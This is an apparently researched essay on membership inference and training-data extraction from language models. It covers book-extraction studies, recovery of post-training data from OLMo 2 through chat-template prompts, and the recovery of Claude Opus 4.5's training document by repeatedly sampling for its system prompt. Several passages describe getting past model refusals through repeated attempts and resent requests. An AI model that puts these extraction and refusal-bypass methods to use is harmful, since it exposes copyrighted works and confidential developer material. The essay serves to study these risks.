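CDD can also miss texts that a model was trained on. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) fine-tuned small Pythia models on math problems and code, repeating some examples up to ten times. LoRA, a common technique, saves computation by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. When Sela used a light version of LoRA to train Pythia 410M on math problems repeated ten times, CDD was right only 51% of the time, barely better than guessing (50%). A test based on the model's probabilities was right 78% of the time. When Sela trained all the weights, CDD reached 96% for problems repeated ten times but stayed at 50% for problems seen once, while the probability-based test detected every problem seen once.

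These models were small, and Sela notes that the original experiments used models with 7 billion parameters. But the result shows that training can leave a measurable trace without making the outputs converge.

SimMIA avoids drift by sampling one word at a time. It gives the model the real text up to each word, samples the next word several times, and measures how close the samples are in meaning to the real word. It repeats this with unrelated texts from outside the training data placed in front, and compares the two results. In Yi and Li's test on Pythia 6.9B, replacing the word-by-word sampling with whole continuations reduced the AUC from 0.70 to 0.56. A 32-word text with ten samples per word takes about 600 queries.

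### Benchmarks that give away the answer

A membership benchmark needs texts that were in the training data and texts that were not. Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training data, so researchers often treat texts from after the model's cutoff as non-members. But recent articles mention recent years, people and events, and a classifier can use those words to separate the two groups without detecting membership.

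Maricato demonstrated the problem on WikiMIA with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a text and how often each appears. After training on labeled examples, it reached an AUC of 0.97 and identified 90% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, without querying a language model. Das and colleagues had found in 2024 that such "blind" classifiers beat the best membership attacks on eight benchmarks. A high AUC on such a benchmark is therefore not evidence that a method detects training. A document's date can be evidence, since a model cannot have trained on text written after it was trained, but checking the date doesn't require sampling the model's outputs.

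Duan and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with a benchmark called MIMIR. It takes members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from the portion held back for testing, so both come from the same sources. Al Sahili and colleagues report that attacks on the benchmark often performed close to random guessing, which is consistent with the N-gram Coverage Attack's AUC of 0.54 on the Pile. They also report the objection that the benchmark makes the task unusually hard by minimizing the differences between the groups, but a test must minimize those differences to isolate the effect of training.

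Maricato then measured how much sampling improves a blind classifier on MIMIR. The classifier alone reached an AUC of 0.65, so even MIMIR's members and non-members differ somewhat in wording. Adding the share of the real continuation that the samples recovered raised the AUC by 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.009 to 0.024. Adding agreement among the samples raised it by 0.001. On average, any improvement from sampling was too small to distinguish from zero.

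The same kind of sampling still gave strong evidence for some individual documents. Maricato took 500 documents from the Pile that contain an email address or phone number, gave Pythia 6.9B the text just before it, and drew 32 samples. For 83 documents (16.6%), the model produced the exact address or number after that text but not after unrelated text. The rate was 35.8% for code and configuration files and 12.1% for prose. The comparison with unrelated text rules out addresses that the model produces everywhere, but not ones that it can guess from a name and employer in the preceding text, so some of the 83 may not be memorized. Even so, the result shows that an average over many documents can hide a minority for which the evidence is strong.

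The newest results on commercial models come from benchmarks that split texts by date. Yi and Li built WikiMIA-25 from Wikipedia events added in 2015 and 2016 and between March and September 2025. With 240 of these texts, SimMIA had an AUC of 0.87 on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a variant that counts only exact word matches had 0.90 on GPT-5-Chat. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) reran SimMIA in the same setting and measured only 0.61 on Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap is too large to be chance in a test of this size, so the setup or the service probably differed.

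Niu and colleagues' own method, WPMIA, uses samples to estimate the probability of each word, once after example texts that were in the training data and once after example texts that were not, and compares the two estimates. Its AUC was 0.66 on Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.78 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.91 on GPT-5-Chat. Much of its performance depends on the examples. On 32-word WikiMIA texts with Pythia 6.9B, the AUC was 0.59 without examples, 0.85 with examples from the same benchmark, and 0.57 with examples from a collection of code.

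In a benchmark split by date, the member examples are old and the non-member examples are new, so the method may partly measure which period a text resembles. Niu and colleagues do not test this with a blind classifier on WikiMIA-25. Date cannot fully explain their results, because SimMIA and WPMIA also beat other text-only methods on MIMIR. But Niu and colleagues used a version of MIMIR that leaves out non-members sharing many seven-word sequences with the training data, and such a filter can itself make members and non-members differ.

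### How far the strongest attacks get

Weak results on clean benchmarks could mean that the attacks are poor or that most training texts leave little trace. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran LiRA, a much stronger attack that no outsider could run on a commercial model (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025).

LiRA requires the attacker to train many reference models, some with a given text and some without it. The attacker records how well each reference model predicts the text and checks which group the target model resembles more. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using 128 reference models for each attack. They assigned texts to training sets at random, so the included and excluded texts did not differ in date or topic.

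When each model was trained once through an amount of data suited to its size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, with 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Even the most confident predictions were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores in one experiment, 713 had been in the training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance.

Repetition made membership easier to detect. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. Texts from late in training were also easier to detect, and longer texts often were too. A long document that a developer uses repeatedly near the end of training could therefore be much easier to detect than an average web page. The study did not test such a document, and all of its models were small by current standards.

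The texts that LiRA detected were impractical to extract, as was much of *The Da Vinci Code*. Hayes and colleagues calculated that a 90% chance of generating one exact copy of the easiest of the 713 members would require about 230,000 samples.

### Testing a suspected leak

Suppose someone has a document that appears to have leaked from a developer and wants to know whether a model trained on it. They can divide it into passages, sample many continuations of each passage's opening, and record the highest coverage. They must do the same with matched controls. Comparing whole documents is best, because passages from one document share a style and are not independent tests.

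On Claude Haiku 4.5, WPMIA flagged 22.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, so a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by about 4.4. If a document had a 10% chance of being in the training data before the test, a positive result raises that to about 33%, and a negative result lowers it to about 8%. These rates come from a benchmark split by date and probably overstate how well the method works on a single document.

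This test works only if the document comes from a source other than the model. If someone assembled it from the model's outputs, new outputs will overlap with it whether or not it was in the training data. Richard Weiss assembled his text from Claude Opus 4.5's outputs, so a high coverage score could not have replaced Amanda Askell's confirmation that the text was based on a real document.

Even a reliable positive result does not show that the developer used the document to shape the model's behavior. The model may have trained on a public copy or on an article that quoted the document at length.

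Scoring requires the real continuation, so it cannot recover an unknown document. Inventing a continuation and changing its words until the score rises would not help, because any text the model has just produced gets a perfect score when compared with itself. The search would end at one of the model's own outputs, with no indication of whether it matches the original.

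## Is repeated sampling needed to extract text from commercial models?

Repeated sampling is not always needed. When a commercial model has strongly memorized a book, one long run can reproduce nearly all of it. Repetition helps mainly to get past an initial refusal and to collect text that a model outputs only in pieces. The best evidence comes from published books, because researchers can check the outputs against the originals.

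### Thirteen books and four models

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They ran the tests in August and September 2025 and saw only the models' text outputs. They mostly chose books that, according to earlier work, Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorized.

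The test had two stages. First, the researchers gave a model part of a book's opening sentence or two and asked it to continue. They went on to the second stage only if the response contained an unbroken match for at least 60% of the rest of the opening. They then repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused, reached an ending or reached a fixed limit on requests. After the first prompt, they supplied no more text from the book, and they kept the temperature at zero throughout.

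Gemini and Grok continued the openings when asked, but the researchers had to circumvent the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. The first stage failed on all four models for one of the 13 books and for a control novel published after the models' training cutoffs.

The researchers scored the outputs by near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that appear in the output in long, nearly exact passages and in the right order. A program finds stretches of identical words, joins those separated by at most two words, and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards any result shorter than 100 words. Words in the gaps don't count. The measure misses some real extraction, such as passages that appear out of order, but it rarely counts a chance match.

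| Book | Claude's attempts at the opening | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 6 | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | – |
| *1984* | 6 | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 43 | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 258 | 92.3% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
| *The Hobbit* | 23 | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
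| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 6 | 35.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 23 | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 6 | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 6 | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 6 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 2,143 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| *Catch-22* | 23 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | – |

A dash means the researchers did not run the second stage. The table uses the paper's detailed results. The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures for the first *Harry Potter* book, including 95.8% for Claude instead of 92.3%.

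Most of the percentages are small, but a small share of a novel can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 3.9% of the first *Harry Potter* book is about 3,200 words, and the longest nearly exact passage from Gemini was 9,070 words long. Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby* reached 97.5% recall but is not a clean copy, because it repeats long passages. Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these results, because they used different settings for each one.

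### What the repeated attempts achieved

The 258 attempts with Claude on the first *Harry Potter* book served only to get a usable first response. The researchers searched for one by checking responses against the part of the opening they had held back, so this stage required only a sentence or two of the book.

The number of attempts is a poor indicator of how much of a book the model has memorized. Claude continued both *1984* and *Beloved* after six attempts, then reproduced 95.5% of *1984* and 2.0% of *Beloved*. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts to continue the first *Harry Potter* book, then refused to go on at the end of the first chapter.

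In the second stage, Claude's run on that book took 480 requests and cost about $120. Each request was for the next piece of text, not another version of the same piece, so the researchers had no competing versions to vote on or combine.

One run was enough once Ahmed and colleagues had found settings that worked, but they found those settings by scoring preliminary runs against the book. They mostly report the run that extracted the most text. With Gemini, they tested nine combinations of settings on every book. The reported run on the first *Harry Potter* book cost $2.44, while all of their Gemini runs on that book cost $171.

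### Why one run can be enough, and how it drifts

For strongly memorized text, the advantage of greedy decoding over a single random sample grows with the length of the text. The first *Harry Potter* book has roughly 110,000 tokens. If each had a probability of 0.999, greedy decoding would reproduce the whole book, but a random sample would do so with a probability of only about 1 in 10<sup>48</sup>, which is too low for repeated sampling of the whole book to work in practice.

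Each correct passage in a continuing run also becomes part of the prefix for the next one, and longer prefixes usually make memorized text easier to extract. A wrong word or a changed comma does little harm if the model then returns to the original text.

If the model doesn't return to the book's text, continuing the process is counterproductive, because every new request builds on invented text. In Claude's run on *Beloved*, 600 requests produced 101,813 words, slightly more than the novel contains, but only 1,957 of them counted as extracted. The run cost $189. In GPT-4.1's run on *A Game of Thrones*, the output soon described the same scene with the same characters in different words.

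Someone without the book would have trouble noticing the change to invented text, because it is fluent and keeps the names and plot. The invented text can also go on for the length of a novel, or alternate with correct text. Claude's output for *The Hobbit* was 167,153 words, of which about 67,000 matched the book in order. The rest included invented text and possibly repeated passages.

Running the same request again at a temperature of zero would probably produce much the same drift, but Ahmed and colleagues extracted more text from GPT-4.1 by restarting it at the beginning of every chapter than from the opening alone. This required the first sentence of each chapter, which someone looking for an unknown document would not have. They also repeated requests that GPT-4.1 had refused, since it sometimes accepted an identical request later. This again helped get past refusals but did not make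 the text more accurate.

Sampling several continuations where a run begins to drift from the book might find the true one. But someone would have to notice the drift and then choose among the continuations, either by checking them against the book or by voting. The experiments tested neither method.

### Fine-tuning and 100 samples per passage

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) relied more on repeated sampling in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then tested them on 81 books left out of the fine-tuning. For each passage of 300 to 500 words, they drew 100 samples at a temperature of 1 and pooled them. The pooled samples reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.4% of a book on average, and its longest exact stretch was 26 words.

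The fine-tuning appears to have restored access to text that the models had already memorized. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels recited books by other authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well on the one book tested, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect.

The 85–90% figure is not comparable with near-verbatim recall because Liu and colleagues counted a word as covered if it fell within a run of at least five matching words in any output, after removing phrases already in the prompt. In tests on authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, average coverage was 48.5%. Runs of five to nine words accounted for 76.6% of the covered words, and runs of more than 50 words for 5.6%. GPT-4o had the highest coverage from these long runs, at 68.9% of *Coraline*.

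Coverage also rises with the amount of text. Liu and colleagues found that coverage averaged 0.9% when they compared a book with an unrelated book, and 11.1% when they compared it with a model's pooled outputs for an unrelated book. The extra text probably explains part of this increase, because 100 samples per passage contain roughly 100 times as much text as the book.

In principle, text that appears in 3% of samples has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100. The coverage figures are totals for all 100 samples, so they don't show whether ten would have found most of the covered text. The closest available comparison is between the longest exact stretch in one output and the longest stretch covered by all the outputs together.

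| Book and fine-tuned model | Coverage | Longest stretch in one output | Longest stretch in pooled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 467 words | 3,761 words |
| *Coraline*, GPT-4o | 91.9% | 394 words | 1,785 words |
| *The Da Vinci Code*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.7% | 59 words | 182 words |
| *Life of Pi*, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.2% | 421 words | 421 words |

Pooling helped a lot with the first two books and not at all with the last. But some of the gain comes from covering more of the book with different prompts, rather than from sampling each prompt many times. The prompts asked for passages of at most about 500 words, so a stretch of 3,761 words must combine outputs for several neighboring passages.

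Pooling also required the original book to determine where each piece of text belonged. The outputs often contained text from a different part of the book than the prompt described. This was true of 39.9% of GPT-4o's exact stretches longer than 20 words. A program that has the book can locate each stretch, but someone reconstructing an unknown document would have to guess the order. They would also lack the prompts, which were summaries that GPT-4o wrote from the original passages, each about half as long as its passage.

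### Comparison with open models

Commercial models can recite as much as open ones in the best cases. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 17 open models and found that memorization varied by model and by book. They also reproduced nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from a short opening and using beam search, which requires access that commercial services don't provide.

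The extraction rates of open and commercial models are not directly comparable. For *The Da Vinci Code*, repeated sampling could extract 12.3% of the book from Llama 3.1 70B, while Claude's single run recovered 0.8%. But the test on Llama supplied the correct prefix for every passage, so an error in one could not affect the next. Claude had only the opening and its own output to continue from, so one early departure from the text could prevent it from recovering the rest. The tests also required matches of different lengths. Gemini's run on the same novel scored zero for near-verbatim recall, yet the fine-tuned version covered 47.7% of the book, in stretches of at most 59 words per output. Such stretches are too short to count toward near-verbatim recall on their own.

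Training a model as an assistant also makes memorized text harder to extract. Most tests of open models use base models, which continue a text, while commercial models are trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in both forms. The base model's coverage of a book reached 92.0%. The assistant version covered 10.5% to 24.5% of the books tested, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. A low extraction rate from a commercial assistant is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorized a text.

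Newer models have replaced all the commercial models in these tests. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat service by late November 2025. On December 9, Ahmed and colleagues found that their procedure still worked on some of the four systems. The rates don't apply to current models, which may have memorized more but may also have stronger safeguards. Extraction has also worked on at least one later model, Claude Opus 4.5, from which Richard Weiss recovered his document.

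### The number of attempts in copyright law

The number of attempts also matters to the legal question of whether a model contains a copy of a book. With unlimited attempts, a model could produce even books it never trained on. Lemley and Cooper's test of whether a work is straightforward to extract avoids this problem, but courts would still have to decide how many attempts are too many.

A passage that takes many attempts to extract can still be strong evidence of memorization. For Llama 3.1 70B, the most predictable unseen passages of a given length have probabilities of about 10<sup>−21</sup>. If a passage of that length appears once in 1,000 attempts, the model's training explains nearly all of the result and repeated sampling explains very little. Technology companies emphasize the repeated sampling. In January 2024, OpenAI suggested that The New York Times had either instructed its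 model to recite articles or picked its examples from many attempts.

Counting attempts is more complicated in the experiments on commercial models, because trying to overcome a refusal is different from trying to obtain the right words. The 258 attempts to extract *Harry Potter* from Claude are evidence about its safeguards, while the run that followed is better evidence of what its weights contain. Both could matter in court, since Ahmed and colleagues note that adversarial use may affect whether an output infringes copyright.

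Legal opinion is divided on whether memorization is copying. Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, argue that their results show that models store copies. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) objects that researchers often treat a model's ability to reproduce training data as legally significant, although how it relates to copying in law is unsettled. A German court ruled in 2025 that both a model's outputs and the memorized text inside it can be infringing copies. OpenAI appealed.

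Lemley, who has represented Meta and Stability AI in such cases, told The Atlantic (*AI's Memorization Crisis*, 2026) that he was unsure whether a model contains a copy of a book or only instructions for making one on request. If judges decide that the model contains a copy, the plaintiffs could seek the destruction of infringing copies as well as damages.

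## What has been recovered of the documents used to shape a model's behavior?

Researchers have recovered many of the examples that developers used to steer open models, and because they had the training data, they could check every output against it. In late 2025, Richard Weiss recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody outside Anthropic has the version used for Opus 4.5, so the accuracy of Weiss's text is still in dispute. A later version that Anthropic published has some of the same sentences word for word, which shows that at least part of the recovery was exact. Voting among instances probably contributed less to the recovery than the attention given to that method would suggest.

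### A million samples from OLMo 2

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tested whether a model outputs the examples its developers used to improve its behavior and skills. They use "alignment data" broadly, to include examples that teach safety, instruction following, math, reasoning and the handling of long texts. Most of what they recovered is therefore questions with answers, not alignment documents, which describe how a model should behave.

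Barbero and colleagues' method uses the chat template, the fixed format that marks where a user's message and the assistant's reply begin. Developers usually introduce the template only in post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on general text, so the researchers reasoned that a model would associate these markers with post-training data. They gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that open a user's turn and sampled at a temperature of 1. The model wrote a user's question and an answer to it. An earlier method called Magpie had used the same technique to produce new training data, and its inventors had left open whether some of the results were copies of existing data.

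Barbero and colleagues compared the outputs with the 939,000 examples that OLMo 2's developers had used for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on sample questions and good answers. They began with 100,000 outputs and an ordinary comparison of the characters:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

An output counted as memorized if its similarity to some training example was above 0.9, a threshold taken from Google's report on Gemini 2.5. By this standard, OLMo 2 had memorized almost nothing.

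The researchers then drew a million outputs and compared them with the training examples by meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers treated each list as a vector and scaled it to length 1. They then multiplied two lists entry by entry and added up the results, which gives a score of 1 when the lists are identical. They counted an output as memorized if its score with the closest training example was at least 0.95. They estimated from this measure that the character comparison had undercounted memorized outputs by a factor of ten or more.

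One output, a five-option question on the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, shows how the measures differ. A training example has the same question, the same correct answer and nearly the same explanation, but all four wrong answers are different. The pair scores 0.986 on the embedding measure but only 0.699 on the character comparison, far too low to count as a match. Longer outputs also tended to score lower on the character comparison, whatever their content.

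Barbero and colleagues are concerned that a competitor could copy the value of carefully chosen training data, and the embedding measure suits that concern. Someone who wants to train a model on arithmetic questions loses nothing if the recovered questions have different wrong answers. The measure suits a document of rules much less well, because a recovered rule with one crucial word wrong could still score highly.

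It is also uncertain how many of the matches would occur by chance. Barbero and colleagues set the threshold by reading randomly chosen pairs at different scores and picking a level at which they thought no reasonable reader would object. They were judging similarity, and math questions can be similar without being copied. In a smaller test with 1,000 outputs for each prompt, outputs that began with the template scored an average of 0.892 against their closest training examples, while those that began with only a general start-of-text marker scored 0.857. Even an unspecific prompt therefore gives fairly high scores, and 0.95 is closer to the ordinary level than it may look. Matched controls, such as questions of the same kind that the developers never used, would show how often outputs reach 0.95 without memorization.

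Repeated sampling here is a search in which outputs are checked against the training data. For every training example, the researchers also recorded the best score among the million outputs. Adding samples cannot lower that score, which varied a great deal between examples. Examples seemed more likely to reappear if they had many near-duplicates, such as several versions of one reasoning problem, or if they resembled material from earlier stages of training. A million outputs is only slightly more than one per training example, so the experiment does not show the limit of what repeated sampling can recover.

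### Training a new model on the recovered examples

Barbero and colleagues also tested whether the recovered material is useful. They collected about 930,000 outputs, filtered them with Gemini 2.5, and fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 7B on them. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on the original data.

| Benchmark | Original data | Recovered data |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
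| Competition math (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Following precise instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

Training on the recovered data worked about as well as training on the original on most benchmarks, even though the recovered data contained only 850 million tokens and the original had 1.3 billion. The results were clearly worse for instruction following, and the researchers suspect that their outputs included too few examples of it.

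These results provide little evidence about memorization, because training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, is a common way to transfer skills and can work with entirely new examples. Barbero and colleagues argue that distillation is partly indirect training on the first model's data, because some of the outputs are close copies of that data, and the matches they found support this. Measuring how much of the benefit comes from the copies would require removing the close matches from the recovered data and training again.

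### Questions from reinforcement learning

More surprisingly, Barbero and colleagues found questions used in reinforcement learning among 100,000 outputs of Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, an open model that its developers made by applying this kind of training to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The questions are only inputs, and the training isn't meant to make the model more likely to write them. In one case, Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote out a polynomial division problem exactly as it appears in the training set, followed by a chain of reasoning and the correct answer.

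A verbatim question could also come from the original Qwen model, whose training data might have included the same problem from the web. Barbero and colleagues therefore compared the probability of each training question before and after reinforcement learning. Many had become more likely, some rising from 10<sup>−11</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup>. That increase reduces the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of generating the question from about 300 billion to about 300,000. The researchers do not know what causes it.

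They then repeated the retraining test for reinforcement learning. They drew 100,000 outputs from a model they had trained on 57,000 questions, filtered out the faulty ones and kept 57,000. A new model trained on these scored similarly to the original on four math benchmarks.

All of this depends on control over the template. Anyone running an open model can start the text with any markers, but a commercial service inserts the markers itself and puts the user's words inside them. Barbero and colleagues therefore limit their findings to open models. They add that a user might be able to imitate the markers on a closed service, though this would be harder.

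### How the Claude document came to light

Weiss did not use this method and was not looking for training data. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, he asked it for its system message, also called the system prompt. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, quotes Weiss as saying that he was used to Claude models inventing sections of that message, but that some responses this time included a "soul_overview" section that seemed too specific to dismiss. He regenerated the response ten times, and the only difference he found was one dropped parenthetical. Gizmodo reported that all ten texts were identical, omitting the exception in Weiss's own account.

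How much those ten responses prove depends on the temperature. Suppose that each was 500 tokens long, that the temperature was 1, and that nine of the ten were identical. The repeated text would have a probability of about 0.9, which requires an average probability of about 0.9998 per token. A model almost never sustains that average when it is making text up. At a temperature of zero, the same agreement would prove very little.

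Weiss then recovered the longer text in steps. According to Potkalitsky's *What We Learned When Claude's Soul Document Leaked*, Weiss ran several instances in parallel from the same starting text, with the temperature at zero. When enough of them produced the same continuation, he added it to the document and continued from there. This cost about $70 in credits. The recovered text covers how Claude should weigh helpfulness against harm, how it should approach ethics, and what kind of entity it is, and includes a section on its possible wellbeing.

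The 14,000-token text that Weiss recovered was too long to have been part of the ordinary system message. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the constitution that Anthropic later published at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published system prompt for Opus 4.5. The recovered text is therefore about four times as long as that prompt. Weiss concluded that it came from training.

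According to Gizmodo, Reddit users soon obtained passages with identical wording. This makes it very unlikely that Weiss made up or edited those passages, but it does little to show that they match Anthropic's document, because every user was querying the same weights. A different model is a better comparison, and Weiss reportedly could not get the older Claude Opus 4 to reproduce the text. If the passages were simply what any Claude model would write about itself, Opus 4 should have come closer.

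### What Anthropic confirmed

On December 2, 2025, in a statement that Willison quotes, Amanda Askell confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She added that the extractions "aren't always completely accurate, but most are pretty faithful to the underlying document". She was still revising the document, and Anthropic planned to release the full version.

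Her statement does not establish exactly how accurate Weiss's version was. Several people had posted text by then, and she spoke of extractions in the plural, without reviewing Weiss's version or pointing out its mistakes. "Pretty faithful" could describe a copy with a few changed commas or one with a few invented sentences.

Askell also said that Anthropic's staff had come to call the document the "soul doc", a nickname Claude had evidently picked up, but that the company did not intend to use it as the name. The heading "soul_overview" may therefore come from elsewhere in the training data rather than from the document. If so, Weiss's matching responses shared at least one detail that was not in the original.

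### The version Anthropic published

Anthropic released the full text on January 21, 2026, as *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), for anyone to use for any purpose. In the accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude models also use it to generate training data, including material that helps later models learn the constitution, conversations in which it is relevant, and rankings of possible responses.

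If Anthropic treated the earlier document in the same way, Opus 4.5 would have trained on its content many times, including in quotations, summaries and discussions. Repetition makes memorization more likely, so this would help explain how a model could recite such a long text. It could also introduce errors, because the model could have learned a sentence partly from a paraphrase.

Two Anthropic employees posted a copy of *Claude's new constitution* on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that it contains almost all of the content of the leaked "soul document" but is more than twice as long. In the comments, one of them confirmed that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.5 on an earlier version. Both said they had not been heavily involved in writing the constitution, so their comparison is a well-informed summary rather than a line-by-line check.

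The recovered opening includes a sentence explaining why a company worried about AI would build it anyway. From "if powerful AI is coming regardless" to the end of the sentence, it matches the published constitution for 32 words in a row, including a parenthetical reference to Anthropic's "core views". Weiss's text was public seven weeks before the constitution, so unless both repeat some older public statement, those 32 words were almost certainly in the document that Anthropic used in training.

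Elsewhere the two texts say similar things in different words.

| Subject | Recovered text | Published constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's mission | "develop AI that is safe, beneficial, and understandable" | "ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI" |
| What can go wrong in a model | "explicitly or subtly wrong values" | "overtly or subtly harmful values" |
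| Who gains from helpfulness | "for both Anthropic and for the world" | "both for Anthropic and for the world" |
| Claude's commercial role | "core to the source of almost all of Anthropic's revenue" | "central to Anthropic's commercial success" |
| Why the company needs a helpful Claude | "generating the revenue it needs to pursue its mission" | "to operate as a company and pursue its mission" |

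Any of these differences could be an edit that Anthropic made between the two versions or a mistake in the recovery. In the third row, an editor might have moved "both" to improve the sentence, but a model or a journalist copying the line could just as easily have moved it. Matching words are evidence that the recovery was right, but the differences are hardly evidence of either an edit or a mistake.

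### False memory or earlier draft

Readers on LessWrong have argued over three features of the recovered text. Some readers think the model's weights encoded things the document never contained, which they call false memories. Others think the recovered text is roughly what Anthropic had written at the time.

Potkalitsky counted six uses of the word "revenue" in the recovered text. One commenter found this surprising, because the published constitution does not use the word in this way, and suggested that the model had absorbed the idea from science fiction about AI systems that exist to make money for a company. But the last two rows of the table show that the constitution makes the same points at matching places in softer language, as one would expect if Anthropic had revised a real passage. Dave Orr, an Anthropic employee whom Potkalitsky quotes, also discussed the matter as if such instructions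 were real. He wrote that training documents contain things the model needs in its current situation, and that a given wording may simply be "the one that happened to work well", but he did not confirm any particular sentence. An earlier draft is still a better explanation than science fiction, at least for the two passages with clear counterparts in the constitution.

The passage on erotic content is harder to judge. The recovered text gives explicit sexual content as its first example of something an operator (a business that builds on Claude) can switch on for its users. Some commenters regard this as a false memory, because Anthropic's terms of service prohibit such content and the published constitution has no such example. They suggest that the memory changed during reinforcement learning, when Claude's responses would often have drawn on what its weights encoded about the document.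 Each update adjusted those same weights to earn a higher reward, so over many updates the stored version could have drifted from the original.

The mechanism is plausible because every stage of training changes the same weights. Barbero and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a model more likely to write training questions, but this is a different effect from distorting an older text. Nobody seems to have tested the idea on Claude.

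The other reading is that an earlier draft contained the example and Anthropic later cut it. This is consistent with the employees' note, which refers to "almost all" of the content rather than all of it. The conflict with the terms of service is also weaker evidence than it first appears. The terms govern what customers may do, while the document covers how a model should treat instructions, and an unfinished draft might not have matched company policy on every point. One commenter went further, suggesting that the recovered text is accurate and Anthropic's public documents are misleading. Another replied that the company would have no obvious reason to train a model to permit requests that it forbids customers to make.

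Claude's behavior doesn't show whether the example was in the original document. Opus 4.5 reportedly refuses to write explicit material unless its instructions state that the user has authorization, which is consistent with the recovered passage. But a model would behave this way if Anthropic had trained it on the example, and also if training had produced the rule by accident and the model then recited it as part of the document. Testing a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning would be more informative, though only Anthropic could do this. If that copy recited the passage without the example, the result would strongly support the false-memory reading.

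The third feature is that the recovered text in places repeats a segment word for word before moving on. This repetition more likely arose during generation than from an accidental duplicate in the original draft. When a document uses similar sentences in two places, a model that reaches the second may continue with the words that followed the first, and so repeat text it has already produced. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version of *The Great Gatsby* also contained repeated segments. If all the instances start from the same text, they are likely to make the same error, and a vote among them will then add the repeated segment to the document.

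### Why nobody can score the recovery

Measuring the accuracy of Weiss's text requires the version that Anthropic used for Opus 4.5, and no published copy seems to exist. A reader of the LessWrong discussion asked to see that version to compare it with the model's output, and got no visible answer. Anima's public archive of the constitution collects versions as Anthropic publishes them, so it cannot contain an unpublished draft. Anthropic has promised to keep an up-to-date version on its website, but that promise does not cover old versions.

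The 2026 constitution is a poor substitute for the earlier document when checking the accuracy of Weiss's text. Weiss's text is about 40% as long, so even a perfect copy of the earlier document could not match more than about 40% of the published one. Every sentence that Anthropic revised would also count as an error. Near-verbatim recall, the measure that Ahmed and colleagues used for novels, makes the problem worse because it excludes matches shorter than 100 words. It would probably exclude the 32-word match in the opening, which is some of the best evidence that the recovery is accurate.

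A more useful measure would be the share of the recovered text that matches the constitution word for word in long passages. That share would be the minimum accuracy of the recovery. The true accuracy could be much higher if Anthropic edited the document heavily.

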